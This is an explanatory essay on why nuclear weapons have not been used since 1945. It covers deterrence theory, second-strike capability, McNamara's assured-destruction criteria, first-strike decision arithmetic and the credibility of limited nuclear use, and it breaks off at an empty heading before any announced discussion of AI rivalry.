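# Mutual Vulnerability and Nuclear Non-Use: The Deterrence Explanation and Its Application to AI Rivalry

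## The absence of nuclear use since 1945 and the deterrence explanation

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. States have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, tested them and threatened one another with them, but tests and threats do not count as use, so the record of non-use has lasted more than eighty years. According to the best-known explanation, deterrence, once two rivals each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, starting a nuclear war would have led to their own destruction. Self-preservation was therefore enough to restrain leaders, even without moral objections. People now apply the same argument to artificial intelligence. They ask whether AI could undo the nuclear standoff between the United States and China, and whether a similar standoff could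 restrain a race to build the most powerful AI systems.

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work on bargaining shaped American nuclear strategy, gave the standard statement of the puzzle in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). He called non-use the most spectacular event of the previous half-century and left open whether it was an achievement or good luck. Many people had expected nuclear war. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote on the front page of the New York Times that thermonuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

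Most of the lecture concerns wars in which a nuclear state faced an enemy without nuclear weapons: the Americans in Korea and Vietnam, the Soviets in Afghanistan, and the British in the Falklands. Schelling credited much of the restraint in those wars to a taboo, or convention, that had developed against using the weapons. But he described non-use between the United States and the Soviet Union as "differently motivated". The prospect of retaliation made starting a nuclear war look unwise "except in the worst imaginable military emergency", and no such emergency came. The deterrence argument therefore fits only the non-use between nuclear rivals.

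### The basic terms

Nuclear strategists distinguish *first use* from a *first strike*. First use means being the first to use any nuclear weapon in a conflict, however limited the use. In 1955, during a crisis over the island of Quemoy, the Eisenhower administration conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Firing a single nuclear shell at a Chinese invasion fleet would have been first use. A first strike is a much larger nuclear attack, meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can launch them. Strategists call an attack on those forces, rather than on cities, *counterforce*. A state that cannot hope to destroy all those forces may still aim at *damage limitation*, which means reducing the retaliation it would suffer, through counterforce attack or missile defence.

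A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing the attacker's nuclear strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* requires the ability to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack. This is the right standard because almost any force could survive a poorly executed attack, and no sensible planner would rely on the attacker making mistakes.

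Two rivals are in a condition of *mutual vulnerability* when each has a second-strike capability and neither can protect itself from the other's. If the expected damage amounts to national destruction, this condition is commonly called *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, the historian Lawrence Freedman traces the acronym to Don Brennan, an advocate of missile defence who wanted to make the arrangement sound deranged. The political scientist Robert Jervis kept the name but insisted that MAD was "a fact, not a policy". Two states can be in this condition whatever their war plans, even if those plans include small strikes on purely military targets.

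Charles Glaser, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, breaks that fact into two parts. A retaliatory strike could destroy either society, and a state can do essentially as much damage by retaliating as by striking first. Glaser estimates that hitting between tens and a few hundred targets, mainly cities, industry and critical hubs, would be enough to destroy a society. The Soviet Union and the United States each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads.

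*Credibility* is the degree to which an adversary believes that a state would carry out its threat. It is separate from capability, since a state with plenty of survivable missiles still lacks credibility if its adversary doubts that it would fire them over the issue at stake.

### From Viner to the nuclear revolution

The idea that fear of nuclear strikes could prevent war is almost as old as the bomb. Nuclear Policy 101's *Required Readings* lists a paper by the economist Jacob Viner from a scientific meeting on 16 and 17 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. Viner speculated that a universal recognition that war might bring nuclear strikes "may make statesmen and people determined to avoid war". *Just Like Yesterday?*, a 2023 review of four books critical of the deterrence theory that later developed from this idea, quotes the line.

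Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, turned speculation about deterrence into an argument in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb's design, had called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror intrinsic to it. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own would gain very little, he argued, and even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the losses. The American military's main job had been to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

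Two of Brodie's supporting points still matter. He thought that retaliation did not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or even the belief that there was a good chance, would deter. He also thought that the victim would know who had attacked, and called the contrary suggestion "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". He expected that a state able to use the bomb without fear of substantial retaliation in kind would find aggression more attractive than before, so he did not think that the bomb's horror alone would abolish war. His argument therefore depends on guaranteeing retaliation, which he made the first step in any American security programme.

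By the late 1950s many people treated that guarantee as automatic. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought they had not done the calculations. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), the RAND version of an article published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959, he challenged an example from the journalist Richard Rovere. In Rovere's example, the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that only an insane adventurer would attack even then. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters able to survive anywhere outside the lip of the crater, Wohlstetter estimated a bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million. He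 called the field's numbers "wildly uncertain", but even if his estimate were a thousand times too low, Rovere would still be wrong.

What deters, then, is the force left over after the enemy has done its worst, and surviving is only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must also:

- operate stably in peacetime at a bearable cost;
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
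- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- penetrate the enemy's air defences;
- destroy its targets despite shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

Deterrence was feasible, in his view, but states would have to keep working at it.

Later in the Cold War, scholars who believed that both superpowers had overcome these obstacles developed *nuclear revolution theory*, the view that mutual vulnerability makes war, arms racing and crises between rivals rare. Kenneth Waltz argued that in a world of two superpowers each could match the other from its own resources, and Jervis used this reasoning to argue that neither would let the other gain a decisive lead. Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* is the fullest statement of the theory, and starts from the proposition that "no one can win an all-out nuclear war". Earlier wars had also ruined countries, but usually the losing ones.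 Under mutual vulnerability the losing side can still destroy the winning side, so military victory no longer protects a country from destruction.

Glaser, who defends much of the theory, limits it to pairs of states that are actually in MAD. The more basic logic of deterrence extends to a nuclear state with a small or fragile arsenal, but conclusions such as the futility of large missile defences may not hold for such a state.

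### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that mutual vulnerability works may mean any of three things. The weakest is the no-use claim, that nuclear rivals will not use nuclear weapons on each other. The no-war claim is stronger, and holds that they will not fight major wars of any kind, since a conventional war might turn nuclear. The strongest is the no-competition claim, that they will largely stop competing, because extra weapons, allies and territory no longer make them more secure.

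Only the no-use claim bears directly on the record since 1945. Decades of arms racing and missile-defence programmes count heavily against the no-competition claim, but they do not by themselves refute the other two, because a government can spend heavily to escape its vulnerability and still fear war in the meantime. *Just Like Yesterday?* reviews books by critics who themselves concede that nuclear weapons have made major war between their owners less likely. The reviewer is less sure that this concession is justified, and notes that statistical studies give mixed results on whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less after controlling for common causes of conflict.

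The no-war claim bears on non-use indirectly, because rivals who never fight a major war never reach the point, with an army collapsing, where a nuclear weapon starts to look like the least bad option. That situation is what Schelling meant by the emergency that never came, and its absence makes the American–Soviet record weaker evidence than its length suggests. The two states avoided a major war with each other for over four decades, so nobody knows what either would have done while losing one. Schelling made the same point about India and Pakistan, saying that if either faced an emergency that invited a limited experiment with nuclear weapons, there would be no history to consult.

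The no-use and no-war claims are also in some tension. If both sides were certain that neither would ever use nuclear weapons, conventional war between them would be as dangerous as it was before 1945. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which conventional war becomes more likely as nuclear escalation becomes less likely. At a National Security Council meeting in May 1958, President Eisenhower reported someone's remark that mutual deterrence was an umbrella under which small wars could be fought. He was sceptical, and Jervis and Glaser later explained why one might be. The chance of escalation never falls to zero, because accidents, misread signals and deliberate limited strikes all remain possible, and even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening enough to deter. On this account, the no-war claim depends on non-use being slightly uncertain, because leaders have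 to believe that the weapons might go off.

### The rival explanations, and the dates

Two other explanations compete with deterrence. One is the *nuclear taboo*, a moral prohibition that leaders or publics have internalised, so that using the bomb seems wrong whatever the military benefit. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was already complaining of a taboo in 1953 and wanted to get rid of it. The other is a *tradition of non-use*, restraint that states keep up out of self-interest, chiefly to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent.

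Unlike those two explanations, the deterrence explanation requires an enemy who can retaliate, at least in the form that makes nuclear use suicidal. It therefore cannot account for restraint that came before mutual vulnerability. This makes it important to know when mutual vulnerability began, and the dates are less settled than one might expect.

| Rivals | Both had tested a weapon by | Mutually vulnerable from | What is in dispute |
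|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | 1949 | Some point between 1962 and 1972 | Austin Long, in Gavin's roundtable, infers this range from Jervis. Long adds that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s doubted that they could keep a second-strike capability. |
| Soviet Union and China | 1964 | No agreed date | When, if ever, China's small force could have survived a Soviet first strike. |
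| United States and China | 1964 | No agreed date | Glaser, in Gavin's roundtable, describes China's survivable force as growing, and reports a debate over whether Washington should try to deny China the ability to destroy American society in retaliation. |
| India and Pakistan | 1998 | Not established | Glaser says only that the pair has the potential to become mutually vulnerable. |

If these dates are right, no two rivals were mutually vulnerable for at least the first seventeen years after Hiroshima, and perhaps for the first twenty-seven, which is between a fifth and a third of the period up to 2026. Mutual vulnerability also cannot explain non-use in wars against states without nuclear weapons, whenever they were fought, unless a nuclear-armed ally might have retaliated on the victim's behalf.

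A defender of the deterrence explanation can argue for earlier dates by lowering the standard. Brodie's test requires only a good chance of some retaliation, and the Soviet Union may have passed it in the 1950s with a force that would have failed Wohlstetter's. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two of the critics discussed in *Just Like Yesterday?*, accept that the small Soviet arsenal of that decade made an American attack less likely in peacetime. They add that it would have made things far worse for the Soviets once a war began, because an enemy wants to destroy vulnerable weapons first. The lower standard also supports only a weaker claim. An attacker who might lose several cities has an excellent reason for caution, but the strong version of the deterrence explanation says that an attacker had no chance of escaping retaliation.

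## Why surviving retaliatory forces make a first strike irrational

For most of history, a country used the same army to defend itself and to threaten its enemy. An invader had to beat the defending army before it could burn the cities behind it, so a state that destroyed its enemy's forces made its own people safe and left the enemy's exposed. Missiles and long-range bombers changed this because they can reach a city while the army in front of it is still undefeated, and a country can use them to punish an attacker even after its own army has lost. Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, argues that the superpowers, once mutually vulnerable, had to rely on dissuading each other from attacking.

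A first strike is an attempt to put them back together. Whether it makes sense depends mostly on the chance that it works completely.

### The decision rule

Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys every enemy weapon, V the gain if it does, and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. Suppose a leader who holds back neither gains nor loses anything. Striking has an expected value of πV − (1−π)D, so a rational leader strikes only if this is positive, which requires V to be greater than D(1−π)/π.

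Suppose the loss of the attacker's country, D, is 1,000 in arbitrary units. If π is 0.9, the gain must exceed about 111 to justify a strike, and an ambitious leader might persuade himself that it does. If π is 0.1, the gain must exceed 9,000. It is hard to think of anything a leader could win that would be worth more than nine times his country's survival.

The rule assumes that an attacker who suffers retaliation gets nothing from the attack. If he kept his winnings despite the retaliation, the gain needed to justify an attack at π = 0.1 would fall from 9,000 to 900, which is still nearly the value of the country.

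The rule's other, more important simplification is that it gives holding back a value of zero, which a leader who expects the enemy to attack cannot count on. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, gave President Johnson estimates that show the problem. If the Soviet Union struck first in 1970, hitting both cities and military targets, 130 to 135 million Americans would die. If the United States struck first, 90 to 95 million would die. In peacetime, the prospect of at least 90 million deaths is enough to rule out a first strike. But a president who was certain that a Soviet attack was coming would be choosing between those two estimates, and striking first would save about 40 million American lives. Using the midpoints and counting only American deaths,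 striking first would reduce the expected death toll if he thought a Soviet attack was more than about 70 per cent likely.

President Eisenhower had made the same point years earlier when he said "we just don't want to lose worse than we have to," a remark quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's sceptical review of Kenneth Waltz's views on nuclear weapons. Surviving forces make an unprovoked first strike irrational, but they remove the temptation to pre-empt only if striking first would save little, which was not yet the case in the 1965 estimates. Those estimates also assumed that the Soviets would hold their fire against American cities until the American missiles had landed.

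### The odds of destroying everything

π can be small even when each launcher is very likely to be destroyed. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. With D at 1,000, the gain would have to be worth about 168,000 to justify a first strike. Raising the chance of destroying each launcher to 99 per cent leaves one survivor on average and raises π to about 37 per cent, so the attack still fails nearly two times in three. To raise π to 0.9, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each launcher.

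These figures depend heavily on the launchers' fates being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared guidance flaw makes every missile miss, and that otherwise every missile destroys its target. Each launcher still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still five. But π is now 95 per cent, because the attack destroys either every launcher or none. For a given average number of survivors, shared causes of failure usually make it more likely that no launcher survives, so having many launchers protects the defender less.

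In 1965, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, 78 of the Soviet Union's 224 intercontinental missile launchers were in underground silos, grouped in threes. If a single hit could destroy all three silos in a group, an attacker faced 26 targets instead of 78. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, the grouping would raise the attacker's chance of destroying them all from about 2 per cent to about 26 per cent. By then the Soviets were building single silos.

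An attacker cannot easily find out which of these situations he is in. Even if he believes the 95 per cent figure, he has no way to rehearse the attack. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, written in December 1964, McNamara admitted that repeated testing could only partly show how weapons would perform in a nuclear war, because so little was known about what one would be like. He added that the enemy's choices were perhaps a more pervasive uncertainty.

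Failing to locate launchers reduces an attacker's chance of success more than missing launchers it has located. Suppose 10 of the 100 launchers are mobile, and the attacker has an even chance of finding and destroying each one independently. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the other 90, its chance of destroying all 100 falls to about 1 in 2,500. If a single sensor network will find either all ten mobile launchers or none, that chance rises to about 20 per cent. Better accuracy and sensing, including AI-assisted tracking, could therefore threaten a force that looks safe when judged only by its number of launchers.

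### How states keep the odds low

An attacker must use at least one accurate warhead to destroy each missile in a dispersed silo, and must find submarines and mobile missiles before attacking them. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the budget for fiscal year 1968, compares the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload for Minuteman II missiles in silos and Polaris A-3 missiles on submarines.

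| Payload counted | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the inventory | $4.5 million | $14.2 million |
| On alert and reliable | $6.2 million | $31.8 million |
| Reliable and surviving a light Soviet attack | $6.9 million | $31.8 million |
| Reliable and surviving a heavy Soviet attack | $62.0 million | $31.8 million |

Silo missiles cost much less per surviving missile than Polaris missiles unless the enemy attacks in strength. The estimated cost per surviving Polaris missile stays the same whatever the size of the attack, because McNamara's analysts did not expect the Soviets to find submarines at sea.

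But owning submarines does not guarantee that a country can retaliate. The Soviet Union had 43 to 48 ballistic missile submarines in 1965, but only 8 to 10 were nuclear-powered, and most had to surface to fire missiles with a range of about 300 miles. The submarines had only recently begun regular patrols. China had one missile submarine, which needed 40 to 45 days to reach American waters, and McNamara expected the US Navy to sink it on the way.

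Bombers depend on warning. McNamara wanted 43 per cent of the American bomber force on alert, with the rest able to disperse in a crisis, and he preferred bases deep inland to protect them from future sea-launched missiles. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's earlier *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) put Soviet deaths at 65 million if the Soviet Union attacked Western military targets and cities without warning, and at 75 million if the West had fifteen minutes' warning.

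A state can go further by launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Nuclear Deterrence, Missile Defenses and Global Instability*, which argues against relying on deterrence, describes American and Russian forces on this kind of alert more than a decade after the Cold War ended. Launching on warning keeps π low but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. McNamara preferred missiles that could survive a surprise attack and let the president choose when to retaliate.

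States also mix these methods. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of destroying each of three forces (silos, submarines and bombers) has only about an even chance of destroying all three, if the chances are independent. McNamara told Johnson in 1965 that more than half of the American force would survive even if the Soviets fired every available missile at it.

An attacker could still try to shoot down the weapons that survive its first strike. McNamara's staff estimated that a programme including missile defences around 47 American cities would cost $35.7 billion over ten years. Even with that programme and an American first strike in 1975, 20 to 30 million Americans would have died, and a Soviet build-up in response could have raised the toll to between 25 and 40 million. McNamara expected such a build-up. In the speech reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces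 ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that a heavy American defence would give the Soviets a strong motive to build enough missiles to cancel it out.

### McNamara's criteria for assured destruction

So far D has been an arbitrary 1,000. McNamara had to give it a real value to decide how many missiles to buy. In June 1962, in *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, he told an audience at the University of Michigan that he favoured aiming at the enemy's forces and sparing civilians. By the following year his planners were using a different standard, which they called assured destruction. The President and the Bomb's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963) defines it as the ability, even on pessimistic assumptions, to destroy enough of Soviet industry and kill enough of the population to rule out a deliberate first strike as a rational Soviet policy. This definition expresses the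 decision rule in words but does not specify how much destruction is enough.

McNamara filled in the blank several times.

| When | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | 30 per cent (68 million) | 50 per cent | 150 cities, plus government and military controls |
| December 1964 | 25 per cent (55 million) | More than two-thirds | Nothing further |
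| By January 1968 | 20 to 25 per cent | 50 per cent | Nothing further |

The 1963 figures come from *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963), in which Kermit Gordon, the budget director, used McNamara's own standard to argue for buying missiles more slowly. He pointed out that, on the Pentagon's expected assumptions, the United States could meet the standard in 1969 without any Minuteman missiles, since its other forces would kill 115 million people and destroy 57 per cent of industry. On pessimistic assumptions, 950 Minutemen would almost meet it, with 66 million people killed and half of industry destroyed. Another 450 missiles would add only 9 million deaths.

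The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* draws on a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's analysts, who described the later standard of 20 to 25 per cent as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense". They also stressed diminishing returns. By their estimate, 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill 15 per cent of the population and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would raise those shares only to 21 and 72 per cent. In the 1964 memorandum, going from 400 to 800 warheads similarly adds only three percentage points to the share of industry destroyed. By 1965 McNamara was using 400 one-megaton warheads as the standard for estimating the force's cost.

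The criteria fell roughly where extra warheads stopped adding much destruction, and were not based on evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. This made them useful for settling an argument with the Air Force but an odd measure of deterrence. The damage estimates also varied, with the same 100 warheads killing about 25 million people in the 1964 table and 37 million in Enthoven and Smith's. McNamara wrote in 1965 that nobody could state the necessary level of destruction precisely, or needed to.

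The criteria did not govern the actual war plans either. The National Security Archive (2018) published a June 1964 Joint Staff review of the guidance for the American nuclear war plan. The plan required 95 per cent damage against the highest-priority targets, and one of its options was meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society.

### Are a few survivors enough?

Waltz thought all these figures were far too high. "Not much is required to deter," he wrote, and a low probability of delivering a highly destructive attack was enough. He thought any state able to put one or two simple fission bombs on Moscow would have deterred the Soviet Union. His example of the United States being deterred was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Even if an American air strike could have destroyed 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he argued, "retaliation by the remaining 10 percent was unacceptable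 to us."

American leaders have shown extreme aversion to the risk of even one terrorist nuclear explosion. *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* infers that they would be about as unwilling to risk one retaliatory warhead, because it is hard to believe that the same leaders could hold such different attitudes to the two risks at once. But their attitudes could change in a crisis. A president would consider a first strike only when something vital was at stake, and people accept risks in an emergency that they would otherwise refuse. Eisenhower, for example, was talking about a war in Europe that had already begun.

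The main opposing argument is that a threat to kill civilians might deter enemy leaders less than American planners assumed, because those leaders value other things more. Payne (2023) follows Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, who held that the Soviet leadership cared most about itself, its military power, its political control and its industrial ability to wage war. McNamara's 1963 criterion included the Soviet government and its military controls, but his later ones did not. Supporters of a small force reply that cities are few, soft and easy to hit, whereas a force built to destroy the enemy's weapons has to be large and gives the enemy a reason to shoot first. This summary of their reply comes from the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), which goes on to criticise them.

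The decision rule suggests that this disagreement over how much a leader minds losing a few cities matters when the defender's force is small. Suppose that McNamara was wrong about Soviet leaders by a factor of ten, so that D was 100 and not 1,000. Against 100 launchers, with π at 0.6 per cent, the gain needed is still nearly 17,000, so nobody attacks. If the defender has only 10 launchers, and the attacker has the same 95 per cent chance of destroying each, he has a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. The gain he needs is then about 670 if D is 1,000, but only 67 if D is 100.

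Waltz's argument therefore requires small forces to be very hard to find. He wrote that bombs are "easy to hide and to move" and that even weak and poor states could manage it. This is the most vulnerable part of his case, because China in 1966, with its lone submarine, had not made its force hard to find.

Advocates of minimum deterrence have also tended to ask for more than a handful of weapons. Payne (2016), who questions their figures, cites one American proposal for 311 weapons and another for 400 to 500. These proposals count the total force, not just the weapons that would survive a first strike, so the difference from Waltz's figure is smaller than it looks, but it is still large.

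Part of the explanation is that the attacker and the defender in a nuclear standoff are cautious in opposite directions. McNamara calculated that one possible Soviet force would kill fewer than 10 per cent of Americans after an American first strike, and he thought that a pessimistic Soviet planner might find this unsatisfactory. Ten per cent was about 20 million people. No American president would have accepted that many deaths for anything he could plausibly have won, so Waltz was probably right about what would have stopped the attacker. But the defender would never have planned on the assumption that so small a retaliation would be enough. As the political scientist Nina Tannenwald notes in Gavin's roundtable, leaders who believed that a secure second-strike force was enough would have built minimal arsenals, and many leaders did the opposite.

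### What the argument assumes

The rule describes one leader weighing one set of odds. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist and Waltz's opponent in their published debate, objected that "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" control nuclear weapons. He argued that military officers are especially drawn to preventive war, which is dangerous where civilians do not firmly control them, so the people deciding may not follow the rule. He also thought that armed forces left to themselves might fail to build survivable forces, so π may be higher than it needs to be, even for a state with plenty of weapons. A weapon could also go off by accident, without any leader weighing the odds. UN inspectors found that the bomb Iraq had been designing could have gone off if it fell from the edge of a desk.

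A rational attacker considers the chance of retaliation, which depends on more than surviving weapons. The victim must also know who attacked, be able to pass on an order to retaliate, and choose to give it. If each of these independently has a 90 per cent chance, and the attacker faces the 100 launchers from before, the chance of retaliation falls from over 99 per cent to about 72 per cent. The gain needed to justify an attack falls from 168,000 to about 2,600. That is still more than twice the value of the attacker's country, so deterrence holds, but the safety margin is nearly gone and adding launchers would not restore it.

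Attribution is easy when missiles are launched from another country's territory, but harder when a bomb arrives by other means. Sagan worried about terrorists whose weapon would have "no return address". Waltz thought that a weak state could retaliate by driving bombs across a border in trucks, but a state could also start a war this way and hope that nobody traced the trucks.

An attacker can prevent retaliation without destroying 100 launchers if he can disable command and control, either by killing the few people who can order a launch or by cutting their links to the crews. A government can guard against this by giving more people the authority to launch, but each extra person could then launch without an order from the top.

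The last assumption is that the victim would choose to retaliate. Once a first strike has landed, retaliation cannot bring back the dead, and a leader might think it both pointless and wrong. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, examines a defender who intends to retaliate even though he believes it would be wrong, because the intention may prevent the attack. The attacker only needs to estimate how likely the survivors are to retaliate. If he puts the chance at 50%, and everything else in the retaliation works, he still needs to gain about as much from striking first as he would lose if his country were destroyed.

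The guess is easiest when the attack has destroyed the victim's cities, because the victim has little left to protect by holding back, and harder when the attacker has deliberately spared them. McNamara's analysts examined such a case for 1971, in which the Soviets struck American military targets but withheld their attack on the cities. Between 3 and 5 per cent of Americans would die, and the Soviets would keep enough weapons to kill another 18 or 19 per cent. The president would then have to decide whether to retaliate while most Americans were still alive and the Soviets could still kill tens of millions of them.

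## Whether limited nuclear use is also suicidal

A nuclear attack can be far smaller than the one McNamara's analysts imagined for 1971. For example, a state losing a war at sea might explode one low-yield weapon over an enemy fleet, killing a few thousand sailors but leaving the enemy's cities and missiles untouched. The victim could still retaliate by destroying the attacker's country, but the attacker's surviving forces would then destroy the victim's, a far greater loss than a few ships.

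The threat to retaliate against limited nuclear use has a credibility problem. Game theorists discount any threat that would leave the threatener worse off when the time came to carry it out. An attacker who reasons this way might expect no retaliation for using one small weapon, and small weapons are the kind leaders are most likely to consider using.

The problem is worse when the victim is an ally. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of massive retaliation, threatening to answer aggression with a major nuclear attack at places of its own choosing. Critics said this left a president to choose between surrender and suicide. *Extended Deterrence* (Lonsdale, 2022) describes how the United States increasingly sought flexibility and credibility during the rest of the Cold War, partly because it had promised to protect other countries.

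### Two ways to make the threat believable

Powell compares two answers to the credibility problem, both of which go back to Schelling. The first is what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance. A state threatens to do something that might lead to all-out war, whether or not anybody wants it, rather than threatening to choose such a war. Schelling pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where both might slip. A nuclear state can take such a step by putting its forces on alert, fighting on, or firing a small nuclear weapon of its own. Each step adds some risk that a false alarm, a broken communications link or a frightened commander will start all-out war.

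The side with more at stake can tolerate more of this risk. Suppose that either side would lose 1,000 in a general war, that the attacker stands to gain 10, and that the victim stands to lose 100 by giving in. The victim would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of general war to avoid giving in, while the attacker should back down once the chance passes about 1 per cent. The victim can therefore credibly threaten a 5 per cent risk of suicide, even though a threat of certain suicide would never be credible. In practice neither side knows the other's limit, and both may keep raising the risk because each expects the other to stop first.

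The second answer is deliberate limited punishment. The victim destroys something the attacker values, such as a naval base, and holds the rest of its arsenal in reserve. The victim could bear the consequences of carrying out this threat, and the attacker has a reason to stop because most of its country is still intact. But the attacker can reply with a limited strike of its own, so the outcome depends on how much pain each side will accept.

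These two answers depend on conflicting assumptions about whether leaders can control a nuclear war. Leaving something to chance works because they might lose control, while limited punishment works only if they keep it, since a small strike that sets off a general war has failed. A government that relies on both has to persuade its enemy that it has enough control to order small strikes, but that nobody has enough control for the enemy to feel safe.

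### The break-even risk

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that *any* nuclear use is suicidal. Suppose limited use is worth 10 if the war stays limited and −1,000 if it becomes general, while holding back is worth 0. If p is the chance that limited use leads to general war, its expected value is 10(1−p) − 1,000p. This is positive only when p is below 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. The threshold changes considerably with these assumptions.

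| Situation | Gain from limited use | Loss from holding back | Cost of general war | Use pays if the chance of escalation is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 per cent |
| The state is losing a war that matters to it | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.9 per cent |
| Missile defences and counterforce attacks would reduce the damage | 10 | 0 | 300 | 3.2 per cent |

The second row describes the emergency that Schelling thought the superpowers had been lucky to avoid. A leader facing defeat compares the risk of escalation with a loss he is already suffering, and may rationally accept ten times the risk he would accept in peacetime.

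Limited use can also be a mistake without being suicidal. If the victim is certain to reply with a small strike that inflicts a loss of 20 on the attacker, the attacker ends up worse off even with no chance of general war. So it is too strong to say that any nuclear use is suicidal. Limited use carries a small chance of national destruction, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on the stakes and the size of the chance.

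Nobody knows the size of that chance. In the basic case, limited use is worth about 5 if the chance is 0.5 per cent, but about minus 40 if it is 5 per cent. No two states have ever exchanged limited nuclear strikes, so a leader has no record to help decide between these figures and must rely on the opinion of staff who may have spent years planning how to keep such a war small.

Repeated strikes make this error easier to make. Ten strikes that each have a 1 per cent chance of starting a general war have a combined chance of nearly 10 per cent. A leader who weighs each strike separately can end up taking that combined risk without ever deciding to accept more than 1 per cent.

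For small attacks, the deterrence explanation therefore depends on fear of uncontrolled escalation. A secure second-strike force makes that fear reasonable but cannot ensure that it stays strong enough to deter. If leaders became confident that they could control a nuclear war, limited use could start to look worthwhile even with both sides' arsenals intact.

### Cost, credibility and precise weapons

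The political scientists Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin argue that scholars of non-use have failed to distinguish between two mechanisms of deterrence. In the *cost mechanism*, leaders hold back because nuclear retaliation would do unacceptable damage. In the *credibility mechanism*, they hold back because they believe the other side would retaliate. Deterrence needs some of both, and with very large weapons the difference rarely matters, because the damage is so great that even a slight chance of retaliation is frightening. The difference becomes important when weapons are smaller and more accurate.

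The B61-12, an American bomb with a guided tail, can be set to a yield of 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons, and half of them might land within five metres of the target. The warhead on a Minuteman III missile has a yield of about 300 kilotons, and half would land within 120 to 200 metres. Lieber and Press estimated that an attack on China's missile silos with Minuteman warheads would kill three to four million people, while precise weapons might kill as few as 700. Figures as low as 700 apply to isolated military targets. Even a small nuclear weapon would kill a great many people in a city, and radiation and fire are hard to predict anywhere.

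Less destructive nuclear weapons could make nuclear use more likely, because both the attack and the probable reply would do less damage. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that precision could make the weapons more usable. But they could also make nuclear use less likely, because an enemy can believe that a president would fire them. Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, made a similar argument in 2018 when he defended having the means to respond in kind.

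Both predictions can be right, depending on what the attacker believed beforehand. Suppose he thinks the victim can only wage all-out war or do nothing, and he puts the chance of all-out war at 0.5 per cent. Limited use is worth about 5 to him, so he goes ahead. If the victim has precise weapons, he might instead expect a 90 per cent chance of a limited reply, an outcome worth minus 20 to him, and still a 0.5 per cent chance of all-out war. Limited use would then be worth about minus 22, so the new weapons would deter him.

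A second attacker is more frightened to begin with. He puts the chance of all-out war at 5 per cent and does nothing. Then both sides acquire precise weapons, and he comes to believe that a war fought with them would stay small. If he now puts the chance of all-out war at 0.1 per cent and the chance of a limited reply at 40 per cent, with a cost of only 5, limited use is worth about 3 to him. The weapons that deterred the first attacker have tempted the second. (In both cases the attacker gets his gain of 10 only if the victim does not retaliate.)

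Advocates and critics of precise weapons disagree partly because they worry about different attackers. Advocates have in mind an enemy who thinks America is bluffing, while critics have in mind one who is deterred only by the fear of chaos.

### The case for limited options

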